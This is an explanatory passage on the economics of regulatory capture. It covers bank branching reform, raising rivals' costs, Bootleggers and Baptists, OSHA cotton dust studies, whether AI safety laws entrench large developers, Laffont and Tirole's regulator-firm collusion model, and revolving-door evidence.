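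*h(t) = p × t^(p−1) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)*

Here *t* is the number of years since 1970, and the *x* terms are state characteristics, such as the share of bank assets held by small banks. Each *b* measures how strongly its characteristic speeds or slows reform. If *p* is greater than 1, reform becomes more likely in every state over time.

Kroszner and Strahan found that raising small banks' share of assets by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation, here about 5 percentage points) lengthened the wait for reform by about 30 percent. The average wait was 15.8 years, so this meant a delay of 4.7 years. The table compares their main results with the predictions of the two theories.

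| Increase of one standard deviation in | Estimated effect on reform | Interest-group prediction | Public-interest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small banks' share of assets | 4.7 years later | Later | Earlier |
| Small banks' financial strength relative to large banks | 2.4 years later | Later | Later |
| Relative size of the insurance industry, where banks could sell insurance | 3.5 years later | Later | Earlier |
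| Small firms' share of all firms | About 3 years earlier | Earlier | Earlier |

The results for small banks and insurers matter most, because the theories make different predictions about them. A legislature that cared only about the public should have lifted the restrictions sooner where inefficient small banks held more of the market, since the restrictions did more damage there, but legislatures in those states acted later. Insurers had reason to fear large branch networks that could sell policies, and reform came later where insurers were strong and banks could compete with them. Borrowers' interest rates and a state's rate of bank failures, both of which should have worried a public-spirited legislature, had no clear effect on when states acted.

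The insurance result was no longer statistically significant when Kroszner and Strahan controlled for differences between regions. The small-bank result held, but it comes mainly from differences between states rather than changes within them. A state whose voters distrusted big banks might have adopted strict limits, ended up with many small banks and kept the limits for longer, even if the small banks never lobbied. Kroszner and Strahan partly answer this objection by controlling for whether a state had banned branches altogether, and the effect of small banks remains large.

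They also examined a 1991 House of Representatives vote on allowing banks to open branches across state lines, which passed by 210 to 208 as part of a bill that later failed. A one-standard-deviation increase in small banks' share of a state's market lowered the chance that a representative voted in favour by about 17 percentage points, while being a Democrat lowered it by about 35 points. The vote therefore does not show that banking interests alone decided the outcome, although party might itself reflect the interests of a representative's supporters. Congress removed the remaining barriers between states in 1994.

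The comparison between states explains which of them acted first better than it explains why so many acted after 1970. To explain the timing, Kroszner and Strahan point to changes that affected the whole country. Their figures show no cash machines in the United States in 1965 and more than 122,000 by 1995, and customers could also put their savings in money market funds by mail or telephone. These changes made local monopolies less valuable to small banks, while computerized credit scoring made it easier for large banks to lend to people and firms they did not know. This is a plausible version of Peltzman's argument about vanishing rents, but the comparison between states cannot test it because the changes reached every state. Kroszner and Strahan also concede that a general turn against regulation could have produced the same rise in reform.

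### When banks asked for weaker rules

Large banks wanted to end the branching limits, and borrowers got lower interest rates when the limits ended. An industry can therefore ask for deregulation that serves the public. But banks also sought to loosen rules meant to limit financial risk. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 allowed banks to combine with securities firms and insurers. In 2000, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act left many derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) largely outside federal regulation.

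Such changes were corrosive capture if the industry used its influence to obtain them against the public interest. The industry had the means to exert influence. Kroszner and Strahan cite an estimate that financial companies' political action committees provided nearly 20 percent of all campaign contributions to Congress in the early 1990s. But many officials sincerely believed that large banks could manage their own risks, so a legislature could have passed the same laws by honest mistake. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 does not by itself show which explanation is right, because the decision has to be judged on what people could have known at the time.

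The most direct evidence would be in the banks' files. If the banks' own analysts warned of dangers that their lobbyists denied, the industry was misleading the government, but if the analysts were as confident as the lobbyists, the industry was more likely mistaken. It would also help to know what well-informed people with no industry ties thought at the time. If most of them supported the change, officials could have reached the same conclusion without industry pressure.

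Comparing agencies or legislators is another test, much like comparing states with many and few small banks. If officials who depended more on the industry for money or future jobs were more lenient than others with similar information, honest error would not explain the difference. Officials' responses to a rule's failure are also evidence, because an official who had only made a mistake should tighten the rule once the failure is clear, unless something other than the industry prevents it.

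The banks' own losses in the crisis are only weak evidence that bankers misjudged the risks. A bank that kept risky mortgages on its books may have believed they were safe. But its executives could also have understood the danger and still wanted weaker rules if they expected to collect bonuses before the losses arrived or expected the government to rescue the bank.

### Why the end of regulation is hard to predict

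Apart from some limited freedom over rates in 1976, the railroads were the last of the transport industries to be deregulated, three months after the truckers. An economist who ranked these industries in 1975 by the rents they still had to defend would have expected the railroads to lose their regulation first and the truckers last, if at all. All the main laws passed within three years of one another, which suggests that deregulation had a common political cause, such as inflation, rather than resulting from separate declines in the value of regulation to each industry.

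The theory explained much better what the agencies had done in the preceding decades. The CAB refused new competitors for forty years, and truckers' licences became valuable because the ICC issued so few. Most states kept regulating trucking within their borders much as before for at least a decade after 1980. Truckers in those states had the same interests as those who lost in Washington, but they did not face a president who was appointing new commissioners and trying to reduce inflation.

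Peltzman himself writes in Lancieri and colleagues that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends. He expects industries to keep influencing the rules after a reform, and railroads may be an example. The Staggers Act made the railroads' financial stability an explicit goal. It allowed a shipper to challenge a rate only if the rate exceeded 180 percent of the variable cost of carrying the freight and the shipper had no other way to send it. By 2000, four railroads had about 90 percent of the market.

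According to the Cato Institute's review, shippers received all the benefits of higher productivity between 1980 and 2000, but the railroads kept about 90 percent between 2000 and 2008. Some shippers have asked Congress for stricter regulation. Rising costs and fuller tracks may explain part of the change, so the change alone is not evidence of capture.

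## Regulation used to raise competitors' costs

Airlines and truckers profited because regulators kept newcomers out. A firm can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule burdens its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The later profits meant to repay that loss are uncertain. When competitors' costs rise, however, they soon cut their output, so the large firm can raise its price or sell more straight away, even if no competitor closes.

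Regulation is only one way to raise competitors' costs. The economist Oliver Williamson studied the *Pennington* case, which concerned American coal mining, and argued that an industry-wide wage agreement hurt small producers, who relied on labour, more than large ones, who relied on machines.

### When a higher cost is profitable

Suppose a new safety rule costs every firm in an industry $1 million a year, whatever its size, and the market price then rises by $0.50.

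| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Extra cost per unit | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| Extra revenue at the higher price | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Cost of complying | $1 million | $1 million |
| Change in profit before lost sales | +$4 million | −$750,000 |

The large firm gains because the price rises by more than its own average cost. Some customers will buy less at the higher price, but the firm still gains unless its sales fall substantially. If it now charges $10.50 for something that costs $8 to make, its gain would disappear only if it lost 1.6 million sales, or 16 percent.

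The price may not rise at all, though. Langenfeld and Morris (1990), in *Rent Increasing Costs*, note that in a competitive market the price equals marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. An annual cost of $1 million doesn't depend on how much a firm sells, so it raises the price mainly by driving firms out. Suppose each small firm earned $750,000 a year before the rule. At the old price it would now lose $250,000, so some small firms close, supply shrinks and the price rises. The closures stop once the price has risen by $0.50, because the remaining small firms then break even. If the large firm expands to serve the closed firms' customers, the price rises less but the large firm sells more.

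A rule can also raise marginal cost directly, for example by requiring a more expensive material. Salop and Scheffman's model covers this case, with one dominant firm that sets the price and many small firms that accept it. If the rule raises the small firms' marginal cost by *ΔMC*, the dominant firm can keep its sales unchanged while raising its price by

*Δp = ΔMC / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f))*

Here, when the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy *e* percent less and the small firms produce *f* percent more, and *s* is the dominant firm's share of the market. The dominant firm is sure to gain if *Δp* exceeds the increase in its own average cost.

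Suppose the rule adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost, the dominant firm has half the market and *f* is 2. If *e* is 0.5, the dominant firm can raise its price by $0.67. If customers can easily switch to other products, so that *e* is 2, it can raise its price by only $0.33. A larger market share also reduces the gain. With 90 percent of the market and *e* at 0.5, the dominant firm can raise its price by only $0.29, because the small firms supply too little to affect the price much. The tactic therefore suits a firm that still has substantial competitors but whose customers have few alternatives to the product.

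Firms can sometimes profit from a rule that burdens all of them equally. In Langenfeld and Morris's example, 76 identical firms each sell 50 units at a price of 62 and earn only a normal profit. They then adopt a restriction that makes each additional unit more expensive to produce, so they all cut output. The price rises to 75, and for a while every firm earns more. The higher profits attract new firms until 104 firms each sell 24 units, still at 75, and earn only a normal profit again. The firms would still resist repeal, because the market could not support so many of them at the old price. This outcome requires new firms to accept the restriction too, and a trade association may be unable to enforce that without a law. This may be another reason an industry would defend regulation after its rents have gone, as most airlines did.

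### Which competitors each kind of rule hurts

Fixed compliance costs, such as audits, reports and legal staff, mainly hurt small firms. A technical standard hurts firms that use a different process, whatever their size. Salop and Scheffman observe that a mandatory product standard can exclude competitors at almost no cost to the firm that already meets it.

Exemptions for existing plants hurt newcomers. If a new factory must install a $20 million filter and an old one need not, even a large, well-financed entrant bears a cost that the old factory's owner avoids. Licensing also burdens newcomers, who must meet its requirements before they can sell anything. Licensing is the closest of these methods to the control of entry that Stigler thought most industries wanted.

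A rule may protect incumbents even if they also have to obey it. The economist Ryan studied American producers of Portland cement after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, using a model in which companies can enter, leave and change their capacity over time. He found that the amendments significantly raised the sunk cost of entry, the money a new producer cannot recover if it later leaves. He estimated the resulting loss in the cement market at between $810 million and $3.2 billion. An analysis that assumed a fixed set of plants would have missed the harm to consumers and got the direction of the effect on incumbents wrong.

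### Bootleggers and Baptists

Politicians rarely defend a rule by saying that it raises a company's profits. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation of how such rules win public support. The article's title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*, Yandle found similar alliances in environmental policy and interstate trucking, and concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it.

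The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public. The bootleggers can contribute money and have a continuing financial interest in seeing the rule enforced. The two groups don't have to cooperate or even know about each other. Yandle argues in the article that a carefully written regulation can restrict competition while citizens believe that its only purpose is to serve them (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025).

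Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Noll's objection to looking for winners applies here too, since a critic can nearly always find someone who profits from a regulation. Finding such a "bootlegger" does not refute the moral argument for the regulation. Sunday closing laws might have reduced drunkenness even if bootleggers profited from them.

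A group's choice between alternative rules is better evidence of its motives. A campaign to persuade people to drink less would have served the Baptists' purpose but hurt the bootleggers. If two standards would protect workers equally well and a company lobbies for the one that only it can meet cheaply, concern for workers does not explain its preference.

### The evidence from textile mills and smelters

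Cotton dust can damage textile workers' lungs. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limits on the dust, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1981. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that such rules could make some of the regulated firms more profitable. They tested this with an event study, the method economists also applied to the railroads. Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, report that the test used the monthly returns of 14 textile firms over twelve months. Both cotton and man-made fibre firms did better than market conditions alone would explain.

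Maloney and McCormick also examined copper, lead and zinc smelters. In 1973 the Supreme Court let stand a ruling that prevented states from allowing clean air to deteriorate significantly. The ruling made it harder to build new smelters in areas with clean air, and shares in companies that already owned smelters rose. This fits the idea that restrictions on new plants benefit the owners of existing ones.

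The cotton result has not held up well. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, used daily returns and 17 events in the standards' history. No single event had a significant effect on share prices. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the industry to lose money or be unaffected. The best estimate, though imprecise, was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value, and larger firms had no advantage. The study is still more convincing than Maloney and McCormick's, which followed the shares of 14 companies over twelve months, a period in which much besides the dust standard could have moved them.

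Feroz and colleagues studied company accounts from 1974 to 1991 instead of share prices. They compared each year's revenue with the assets, shareholders' capital and costs that firms used to produce it, allowing for competition from imports. Surviving firms became more efficient after the standard took effect, and the disadvantage fell disproportionately on smaller firms. But the surviving firms had also bought modern machinery, which raised productivity as well as reducing dust. This could have made them more profitable even if their competitors' costs had not changed. The weakest firms were also more likely to disappear, which makes any group of survivors look better.

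There is little sign that the industry wanted the standard. Its trade association, the American Textile Manufacturers Institute, challenged the standard up to the Supreme Court. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, but this suggests at most that some later came to value it. In *Cotton dust regulation* (1984), Viscusi also found that the standard improved workers' health as expected and cost much less than forecast, though still far more than he thought the improvement was worth.

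Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas studied manufacturing more broadly in *Predation through Regulation* (1987). They distinguished two effects of workplace and environmental rules. The direct effect is the cost of complying, and the indirect effect is the advantage a firm gains when the rules burden its competitors more. Rules can burden some firms more because compliance costs small firms more per unit of output or because inspectors enforce the rules unevenly. Bartel and Thomas estimated the effects on profits and wages from differences between industries, and concluded that the rules favoured large, unionized firms in the older industrial states over small, non-union firms in the South and West. If workers shared the gains through higher wages, their unions would have had a financial reason to support the rules, in addition to safety. The results do not establish whether anyone intended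 the rules to have this effect.

Some other evidence also suggests that environmental regulation burdens small plants more than large ones. *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* reports that between 1972 and 1977 the number of plants fell in industries with high pollution-control costs and rose in other industries. The remaining plants in the high-cost industries were also much larger on average. However, these industries used relatively more energy, and the price of oil rose sharply in 1973, so regulation may not have been the main cause.

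More recent research suggests that the balance between compliance costs and protection from competitors varies from firm to firm. *Environmental regulation, pollution, and shareholder wealth* (Choi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) compared American companies with different exposure to areas that failed federal air-quality standards, where regulation is stricter. It found that exposure brought both costs and protection, and that either could be larger. Incumbents therefore may not gain from a strict rule, even where it clearly makes entry harder.

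### Do AI safety laws entrench the largest developers?

Many critics of AI safety laws expect them to strengthen the biggest companies. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular technology entrench incumbents. Citing Stigler and Olson, he expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules intended to restrain them. He would rather leave most new problems to general law, such as the law on fraud and compensation for harm.

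Large AI developers may dominate the market even without safety laws. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) studied the market for large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses. These models are very expensive to train but cheap to run, so a developer with more customers has a lower average cost. Scarce computing power, data and skilled staff also make it hard to enter the market. So if only a few developers remain after a safety law passes, that is weak evidence that the law was responsible. Vipra and Korinek worry that incumbents will lobby for rules that deter new competitors, and that concentration will lead to more capture, but they still recommend safety and quality standards for the most capable models.

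The effect of a fixed compliance cost depends on which developers have to pay it. Suppose an annual safety review costs $10 million. That is only 1% of what a company spends if it trains a $1 billion model, but it could ruin a company that spends $5 million adapting an older one. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among developers of less advanced models. A law that applied to everyone could therefore remove much of the competition from smaller developers while doing little to protect the leading developers from one another.

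Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 measure, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If complying cost $5 million a year, a developer just above the threshold would spend 1 percent of its revenue. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 10 percent if it were covered, but it is exempt. The measure therefore imposes compliance costs only on large developers, whereas in the earlier example the small firm's cost per unit rose twenty times as much as the large firm's. If the large developers raise prices to cover the cost, their exempt competitors can raise prices too or take some of their customers.

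The exemption may still leave the largest developers with some advantages. Companies close to the threshold have a reason to stay below it, and above it, a company with $600 million in revenue bears a greater burden relative to its size than one with $60 billion. Large customers might also demand that exempt developers follow the same procedures, which would impose some of the cost without any legal requirement. But the claim that the law entrenches the largest developers requires evidence that these indirect effects outweigh the direct effect of exempting smaller ones.

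OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, backed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, bills about independent assessment of AI systems. Their support is consistent with an attempt to raise rivals' costs, but a developer may instead believe that a bill is good policy, or may already do most of what it requires. It may also accept a mild law because it expects a stricter one otherwise, much as Charles Francis Adams accepted a stronger railroad commission than he wanted. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would have to show that the companies moved the bills away from the public interest and towards their own.

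The amendments that the companies requested would be better evidence than their public endorsements. A developer that wanted to burden small competitors would oppose exemptions for them, or ask for an assessment that only a large company could afford. Such requests would not prove capture, because a small company with little revenue might build a dangerous system. Legislators could compare the request with a cheaper rule that dealt with the same risk, and the case for capture would be much stronger if the large developer opposed that rule without a good safety reason.

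## Laffont and Tirole: collusion between the regulator and the firm

To compare rules, a legislature needs to know what each would cost. The firms know, but they may exaggerate, so the legislature relies on a regulator to find out. Stigler and Peltzman pay little attention to the difference between the legislature that makes the law and the regulator that applies it, and their models do not explain what happens when the regulator learns the costs but does not report them.

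The difference matters because much of an agency's power comes from what it knows. A legislature that wanted low prices and knew a firm's costs could set the price itself, leaving the agency with no favours to offer and the firm with little reason to lobby it. *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets*, a study of two monopolies that sell competing products, finds that regulated firms earn no rents when their regulators are fully informed, and so have no incentive to lobby them.

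Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a supervisor who may collude with a worker against their employer. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) applies the idea to regulation, and their 1988 working paper of the same title sets out the model in full. The model's three tiers are Congress (the political principal), a regulatory agency, and a monopoly firm.

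### Who knows what, and when

Events in the model happen in this order:

1. The firm learns whether its costs are low or high. Congress knows only how likely each is.
2. The regulator investigates, and either finds proof of the firm's costs or finds nothing. The firm knows which.
3. Congress announces how it will pay the firm and the regulator.
4. The firm can secretly offer the regulator something in return for silence.
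5. The regulator hands over the proof or claims to have found none. It can hide evidence but cannot forge it.
6. The firm produces, and Congress pays as it promised. Congress can see what the firm spent, but not how hard its managers tried to save money.

The firm wants the regulator to stay silent only if the regulator has proof that the firm's costs are low, because a firm with high costs has no reason to hide them.

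### How much the firm gains from secrecy

Suppose a project would cost a high-cost firm $12 million and a low-cost firm $10 million if the managers made no effort to save money. Each unit of effort reduces the cost by $1 million, but *e* units take time and trouble that the managers value at *e²/10* million dollars. More effort is worthwhile until the added burden of another unit, *e/5* million dollars, equals the $1 million it saves. The efficient effort is therefore 5 units, which saves $5 million and imposes a burden of $2.5 million on the managers.

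Congress reimburses the firm's spending and adds a payment for the managers' effort. If it wants a high-cost firm to make an effort of 5, it has to offer $2.5 million to any firm that completes the project for $7 million. A low-cost firm could accept the same offer and reach $7 million with an effort of only 3, which costs its managers $0.9 million. It would keep the other $1.6 million as a rent. More generally, for an effort of at least 2, the rent in millions of dollars is

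*R(e) = e²/10 − (e − 2)²/10 = 0.4(e − 1)*

Congress would prefer the low-cost firm to make the efficient effort too and finish the project for $5 million. But the firm will agree only if it earns at least as much as it would by posing as a high-cost firm. Without proof that the firm is low-cost, Congress therefore has to let it keep the rent.

Congress can reduce the rent by asking for less effort from firms that claim to have high costs. If it asks them for an effort of 3, they finish the project for $9 million and receive $0.9 million for their effort. A low-cost firm could finish for the same $9 million with an effort of 1, so its rent falls to $0.8 million. But when a firm's costs really are high, its effort now produces a net saving of $2.1 million instead of $2.5 million, an efficiency loss of $0.4 million.

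Economists describe this as reducing the power of the incentive scheme, which is the share of its own cost savings that the firm keeps. Managers increase their effort until the reward for another unit no longer makes up for the extra work. Congress has to let the firm keep all of each extra dollar it saves to get an effort of 5, as under a fixed-price contract, but only 60 cents to get an effort of 3. Under a pure cost-plus contract, which covers whatever the firm spends and adds a fixed fee, the firm keeps none of its savings and makes no effort.

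### The price of the regulator's silence

If the regulator proves that the firm's costs are low, Congress can demand the project for $5 million, pay $2.5 million for the effort, and leave the firm no rent. The firm would therefore pay up to the whole rent to keep the proof hidden.

However, a dollar spent by the firm is usually worth less than a dollar to the regulator. A bribe can lead to prison, and an expensive dinner is worth less to most people than its price in cash. If each dollar is worth *k* dollars to the regulator, Congress can prevent a deal by offering a reward for proof of low costs of at least

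*reward ≥ k × R(e)*

This is the collusion-proof condition. Laffont and Tirole write it as *(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ(e)*, where *s₁* is the regulator's income after reporting the proof, *s₀* is its income after reporting nothing, *Φ(e)* is the rent and *1/(1 + λ)* is the same as *k*. If a dollar from the firm is worth 40 cents to the regulator, the example gives these results, in millions of dollars:

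| | Effort of 5 | Effort of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of a low-cost firm without proof | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Reward needed for reporting proof | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Efficiency loss if costs are high | 0 | 0.40 |

Weaker incentives therefore reduce both the rent Congress pays the firm when the regulator finds nothing and the reward Congress pays the regulator for finding proof.

Whether this is worth the efficiency loss depends on how often each case arises. Suppose three-quarters of firms have low costs and the regulator finds proof half the time. Suppose also that raising a dollar in taxes does 30 cents of damage to the economy, roughly the figure that Laffont and Tirole cite for the United States. A dollar of rent or reward then costs society only 30 cents, because someone else receives the dollar. Reducing the effort from 5 to 3 has three effects:

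- The regulator finds nothing and costs are high, with a probability of 1/8. Society loses $0.4 million of savings and $0.12 million of tax damage, or $65,000 on average.
- The regulator finds nothing and costs are low, with a probability of 3/8. The rent is $0.8 million lower, which saves society $90,000 on average.
- The regulator proves that costs are low, also with a probability of 3/8. The reward is $0.32 million lower, which saves $36,000 on average.

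The change is worth $61,000 overall. To find the best effort, let *ν* be the share of low-cost firms, *p* the chance that the regulator finds proof and *d* the damage done by raising a dollar in taxes. With this effort cost and cost gap, Laffont and Tirole's condition becomes

*1 − e/5 = 0.4 × d/(1 + d) × ν/(1 − ν) × (1 + kp/(1 − p))*

The last bracket shows the effect of possible collusion. It equals 1 if a dollar from the firm is worth nothing to the regulator, and it grows as side payments become more valuable to the regulator. The table shows how the best contract changes in the example.

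| Value to the regulator of $1 from the firm | Effort asked of a high-cost firm | Share of savings it keeps | Rent of a low-cost firm without proof | Reward for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3.6 | 72% | $1.05 million | $0 |
| $0.20 | 3.3 | 67% | $0.94 million | $0.19 million |
| $0.40 | 3.1 | 61% | $0.82 million | $0.33 million |
| $0.80 | 2.5 | 50% | $0.60 million | $0.48 million |

### Capture that changes policy without taking place

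The firm's rent falls as the regulator becomes easier to influence, because Congress anticipates collusion and reduces what the firm could gain from it. Having more influence can therefore hurt an interest group, whereas in Stigler's theory an industry that can influence officials more easily should do better.

No bribe is paid in this version of the model, but the possibility of one changes the contract. Laffont and Tirole compare the collusion that occurs to the tip of an iceberg, whose larger, hidden part is the rules designed to prevent it. An absence of bribery is therefore poor evidence that the danger is small. This case would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the industry has not moved policy in its own favour. The public still loses, however, because high-cost firms cut their costs less and the regulator has to be rewarded.

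The prediction of weak incentives is hard to test. Even with an incorruptible regulator, the best contract in the example lets a high-cost firm keep only 72 percent of its savings, because Congress sometimes lacks proof. A contract that resembles cost-plus may therefore result from a lack of information, without any collusion. A better test would compare equally uninformed agencies that differ in how easily firms can reward their staff. The theory predicts weaker incentives where staff are easier to reward.

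### Groups that benefit from silence

Other groups may also want the regulator to withhold evidence from Congress. Laffont and Tirole give the example of people who live near a polluting factory. If the regulator proves that the factory's costs are high, Congress can give it strong incentives to save money without worrying about a rent. The factory's costs and price then fall, and it produces and pollutes more, so the residents would prefer Congress not to have the proof.

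Suppose the factory makes 100 units when the regulator reports high costs and 90 when it reports nothing, and each unit does $10,000 of harm to the residents. The regulator's silence is then worth $100,000 to them. If Congress changes these quantities to 98 and 94, silence is worth only $40,000, and Congress can pay the regulator a smaller reward for reporting. But to get 94 units when the regulator reports nothing, Congress has to give a factory that claims high costs a stronger incentive to save, which increases the rent of a low-cost factory. Better-organized residents can therefore make the firm richer, even though they want it to produce less.

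In Becker's model, pressure from one group offsets pressure from another, but in Laffont and Tirole's, the firm and the residents both gain when Congress is uninformed, so the harm from their influence can add up. This result depends on the factory being essential. If Congress can do without the factory, pressure from the residents may persuade Congress to allow production only by a low-cost firm, which would then lose its rent because it could no longer gain by claiming high costs.

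Consumers have no such influence over the regulator, even if they organize. The only favour this regulator can sell is to withhold information from Congress, and consumers want low prices and high output, which are easier to achieve when Congress is well informed. The same is true of environmentalists when a factory reduces pollution by installing equipment rather than by producing less, because they then want the equipment to be cheap. Laffont and Tirole conclude that a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, by which they mean regulation under which Congress knows much less than the industry.

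This adds to Olson's explanation of why consumers lose, but probably overstates their weakness. Real regulators also interpret vague laws and choose which complaints to pursue, so consumers may have favours to ask for. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that consumer groups can act as watchdogs. If these groups bring Congress information about the industry, better organization among consumers may improve regulation.

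The same reasoning offers another explanation for cross-subsidies, which Peltzman attributed to opposition that grows faster than prices. Suppose two groups of customers have the same demand, but one is cheaper to serve, and Congress does not know which. Congress would like to charge the cheaper group less, so the other group has a reason to pay the firm to lie about its costs. A single price removes that reason. In the model, Congress chooses a single price when the difference in cost is small, and the customers who are cheaper to serve then subsidize the others.

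### Which assumptions matter most?

The model assumes that the secret deal between the firm and the regulator is enforceable, although a regulator who has kept quiet cannot sue a firm that refuses to pay. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, replace the enforceable deal with a repeated relationship. The firm faces a new decision in every period, while the agency's experts come and go. The firm has a reason to keep its promises if later experts can see how it treated earlier ones. They usually cannot see a bribe, but they can see that a former official has a well-paid job with the firm. A firm may therefore prefer to reward regulators with jobs even when it could bribe them.

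A firm might also pay the regulator not to investigate, so that there is never any proof to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility and a cost of supervision to Tirole's 1986 model. They find that the principal can sometimes ignore this kind of collusion, depending on how likely supervision is to produce information and how much it costs, so the result is reassuring only for industries that are easy to inspect.

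The results depend more on the assumption that nobody can forge evidence. If forgery were possible, a reward for proof of low costs would encourage a regulator to fabricate it, or to threaten an honest firm with false evidence. Much of what regulators report is also a matter of judgement, such as whether a safety risk is acceptable. Laffont and Tirole find that bribes can be useful when a report cannot be verified. In the example of the two customer groups, Congress may do better to let the cheap group pay the firm to tell the truth than to set a price that removes all temptation. A second regulator who could check the first one's report might also help.

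The model's least realistic assumption is that Congress wants only to maximize social welfare. Laffont and Tirole admit that this is an oversimplification, since interest groups influence members of Congress too, but defend it as a first step. They suggest that the "regulator" could stand for an agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it, with the rest of Congress as the principal. This answer works well for a law that benefits one committee's allies, but less well for industries with supporters throughout Congress, such as the truckers whom Gerald Ford was afraid to offend.

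Laffont and Tirole also concede that their model cannot explain why laws limit what a regulator may do, because a benevolent Congress would never gain by restricting its own choices. Real legislators often write such limits into law, perhaps because they do not trust their successors.

Even a benevolent Congress may struggle to offer the rewards that the model requires. Most civil servants receive fixed salaries, and few earn a bonus for proving that a firm has exaggerated its costs. Congress can reward or punish an agency by changing its budget or powers or by holding an embarrassing investigation, but this may matter little to the official who found the evidence. If the reward is zero and side payments are possible, the collusion-proof condition holds only when the rent is also zero. In the example, Congress would have to either give firms that claim high costs a pure cost-plus contract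 or accept that the regulator will sometimes hide what it knows.

### The revolving door

Laffont and Tirole consider cash bribes an uncommon form of side payment in the United States and the hope of a later job a more widespread one. They also mention friendship with people in the industry, a firm's choice not to criticize an agency publicly, and campaign contributions to politicians with influence over the agency. Some influence involves no payment. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 studies, concludes that capture in established democracies usually has less to do with bribery than with subtle social processes.

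The revolving door is the movement of staff between agencies and the industries they regulate. It can work as a quid pro quo, in which an official is lenient and the firm later offers them a job. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who thought officers might damage their chances of a second career by controlling contractors too strictly. The officer and the contractor need not discuss the exchange, as long as officers notice who gets hired.

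But a later job is a side payment only to the extent that the firm is paying for the favour. Suppose a bank pays a former official $300,000 because her knowledge of the rules is worth that much to it. The bank would have hired her even if she had been strict as a regulator. If her knowledge is worth only $220,000, the other $80,000 may be payment for past leniency or for her contacts.

Expertise can also make the revolving door work in the public's favour. A government lawyer who wins difficult cases against companies shows future employers how good she is, so the prospect of a private job could make her stricter. Before they leave, officials who go on to private jobs should be more lenient than their colleagues if the jobs are a quid pro quo, and stricter if employers reward displays of expertise.

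Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) tested these predictions in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, those who later joined private law firms had obtained tougher results, as the expertise account predicts, but some narrower comparisons suggested leniency.

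This is good evidence against the idea that the prospect of private work generally makes the SEC's lawyers go easy in court. It is weaker evidence about their motives, since the ablest lawyers may win more cases and receive more job offers without trying to impress anyone. The study also covers only cases that the SEC brought. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator helps the firm by hiding evidence, so there would usually be no case to study.

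In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used published CVs to trace when people moved between private employers and American banking regulators. More regulators left for private jobs in periods of intense enforcement, the opposite of what one would expect if banks hired them mainly to reward leniency. The researchers thought the pattern fitted what they call regulatory schooling, in which officials learn the rules and private employers value that knowledge.

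Banks may need more help with the rules when enforcement is strict, so the timing does not show that the people who left had been strict themselves. The figures also describe flows of workers rather than individual decisions, so they could miss favours by a minority of officials. Schooling could also harm the public, because officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to prefer complicated ones.

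The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office, where researchers can observe individual decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, which an examiner's familiarity with one firm's technology would not explain.

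The results may differ because the officials have different jobs. A law firm that defends companies in court wants lawyers who can win, and a government lawyer can show that ability by winning cases against the firm's clients. Rejecting applications may do much less to show employers that a patent examiner has skills they want. If so, the revolving door is most dangerous where officials have little chance to show their skill by being strict.

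In Laffont and Tirole's model, anything that makes side payments less valuable allows stronger incentives. In the first example, if a waiting period before officials could join the industry cut the value of a promised dollar from 40 cents to 20, the reward needed at an effort of 3 would fall from $0.32 million to $0.16 million. But restricting later jobs makes it harder for an agency to recruit experts and removes whatever motive officials have to impress future employers by being strict.

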